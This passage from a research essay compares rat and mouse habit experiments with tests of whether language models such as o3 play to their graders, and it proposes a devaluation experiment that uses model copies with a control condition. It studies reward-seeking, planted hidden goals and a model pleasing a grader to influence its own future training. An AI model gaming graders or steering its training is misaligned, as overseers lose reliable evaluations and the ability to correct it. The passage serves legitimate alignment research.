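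Longer training seems to have had opposite effects on rats and on o3. Rats trained for a long time on one lever stopped responding to changes in the food's value, while o3 became more sensitive to its beliefs about the grader. The comparison is loose, because the rat test changed the value of the outcome and the o3 test changed how to obtain it. But the variety of the training may explain part of the difference. Dolan and Dayan report that habits form when animals repeat a single action for a single outcome. A model that trains on many kinds of task can't rely on one fixed response, so it benefits from working out what each grader rewards.

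Planted goals probably differ from those that arise in ordinary training. Researchers plant them with a fairly small amount of material on one subject, and Højmark and colleagues suspect that the preferences they planted were surface patterns. A tool could therefore detect planted goals easily and miss natural ones. The Redwood models and o3 are closer to the natural case, and the belief test gave plausible results for both, but nobody knows the right answer for o3. The evidence for the lens is weaker here, because the suspicious words in MacDiarmid's model appeared before it had learned anything from rewards.

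Brain research contributed little to these results directly. None of the model experiments used brain recordings, and Højmark and colleagues introduce their test with examples from machine learning, such as a game-playing program that learned to run to the right instead of collecting a coin. The rat lesions don't show where to look in a language model either. The animal experiments are more useful for identifying which tests are still missing.

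To devalue reward for a model, researchers could give three copies of it documents in which the grader and users want opposite coding styles. The first copy would also learn that the grader's scores shape its future training, the second that OpenAI deletes the scores unread, and the third that grading has stopped. If the model pleases the grader to influence its training, only the first copy should use the grader's preferred style. If it values the score itself, the second copy should use it too, and if it defers to graders out of habit, all three should.

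The researchers could add a control modeled on the mice's second flavor. A fourth copy would learn that essays are no longer graded but that scores for code still shape its training. It should write code as the first copy does, unless reading about the end of grading changes its behavior in general. Before interpreting unchanged behavior as a habit, the researchers would also have to check that each copy recalled the new fact while writing code.
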